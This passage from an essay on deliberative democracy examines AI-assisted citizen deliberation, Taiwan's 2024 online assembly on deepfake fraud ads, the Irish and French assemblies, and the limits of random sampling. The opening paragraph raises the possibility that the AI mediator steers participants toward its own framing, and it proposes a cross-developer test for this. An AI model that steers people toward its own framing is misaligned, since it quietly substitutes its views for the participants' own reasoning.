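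The system does not check facts or keep people on topic, as a good mediator would, and the members never speak to one another. Someone may approve a well-written paragraph without knowing why her neighbour disagreed with her, but Habermas's theory depends on people giving each other reasons. Members may also converge because the model has steered them towards its own framing. Researchers could test for this by giving the same opinions to models from different developers and checking whether the final statements consistently lean in different directions.

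### Taiwan's assembly on deepfake advertisements

In early 2024, advertisements on Taiwanese social media used deepfakes of well-known people to promote fake investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to an online assembly on the problem. In March, 447 citizens met in small video groups, with software helping to run the discussions. They supported requiring platforms to verify who had paid for an advertisement, and to share responsibility for victims' losses if they did not.

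Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July that included duties of this kind. Supporters of the assembly report that impersonation advertisements then fell by 94%. Audrey Tang, one of the assembly's best-known advocates, was digital minister when it met. Tang is also a co-author of the draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which recommends channels for public deliberation.

The case shows that an assembly can meet online and consider a technical question within months of a problem arising, which is impressively fast. The 94% figure is harder to interpret because it covers advertisements, not the number of victims or the money they lost. It also depends on how the advertisements were counted. A count based on public reports could fall because people stopped reporting, and one based on automated searches could fall because criminals learned to avoid them. Criminals may also have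 moved to private messages, where neither method would find them.

At the same time, the law brought new penalties, platforms tightened their checks on advertisers, and the publicity probably made people more careful. To find out whether the law worked, researchers could compare the trend with that in a similar country where the same platforms had not changed their rules. Losses from investment fraud would be a better measure than the number of advertisements.

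Even if the law caused the whole fall, that would not show that the assembly did. The fraud had already made voters angry, and parliament might have passed much the same law without consulting 447 people. The assembly contributed only if its recommendations led legislators to add duties or helped them overcome opposition, and the percentage does not measure either effect.

The citizens also chose to restrict access, but for advertisers instead of the public. A company that pays to reach thousands of strangers has a weaker claim to anonymity than a resident who comments on a local rule.

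### What an assembly cannot replace

Critics object that most assemblies can only advise. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. A government that can choose which recommendations to accept may use an assembly to make its own policy look popular.

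Giving assemblies binding power would create a different problem, because members serve for only a few weekends and voters cannot remove them. A legislature could instead promise in advance to vote on the recommendations, or require ministers to publish their reasons for rejecting any of them. Elected officials would remain responsible, but would find it harder to ignore an inconvenient result.

Assemblies are also too slow and expensive for routine work. Spangher and colleagues' collection contains 17,198 rules proposed by US federal agencies over ten years. An assembly of only 50 people for each rule would require about 86,000 people a year. Most of those rules concern matters such as reporting forms and technical standards, on which a randomly chosen group would have little to add. An assembly makes more sense where people disagree about what they value, such as how much they would pay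 for cleaner air.

The most serious objection to random sampling is that it cannot replace a person's own right to be heard. If the South Coast district drew 100 members from its 17 million residents, each resident would have a one-in-170,000 chance of a seat. The dry cleaner who knows that a solvent corrodes her machines would almost certainly be left out. A tenant facing eviction needs a hearing in her own case, even if a court fairly chose a hundred other people to discuss housing.

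An agency can keep comments open for facts and objections, and use a panel of randomly selected people when it wants to know what the public prefers. Officials would then have less reason to count emails, and campaigns would have less reason to send them. If the South Coast board had wanted to know whether residents would accept higher heater prices for cleaner air, two separate panels with different organisers would have been more informative than 20,000 emails. If the panels had disagreed, the board would also have learned how much the answer depended on who ran them.
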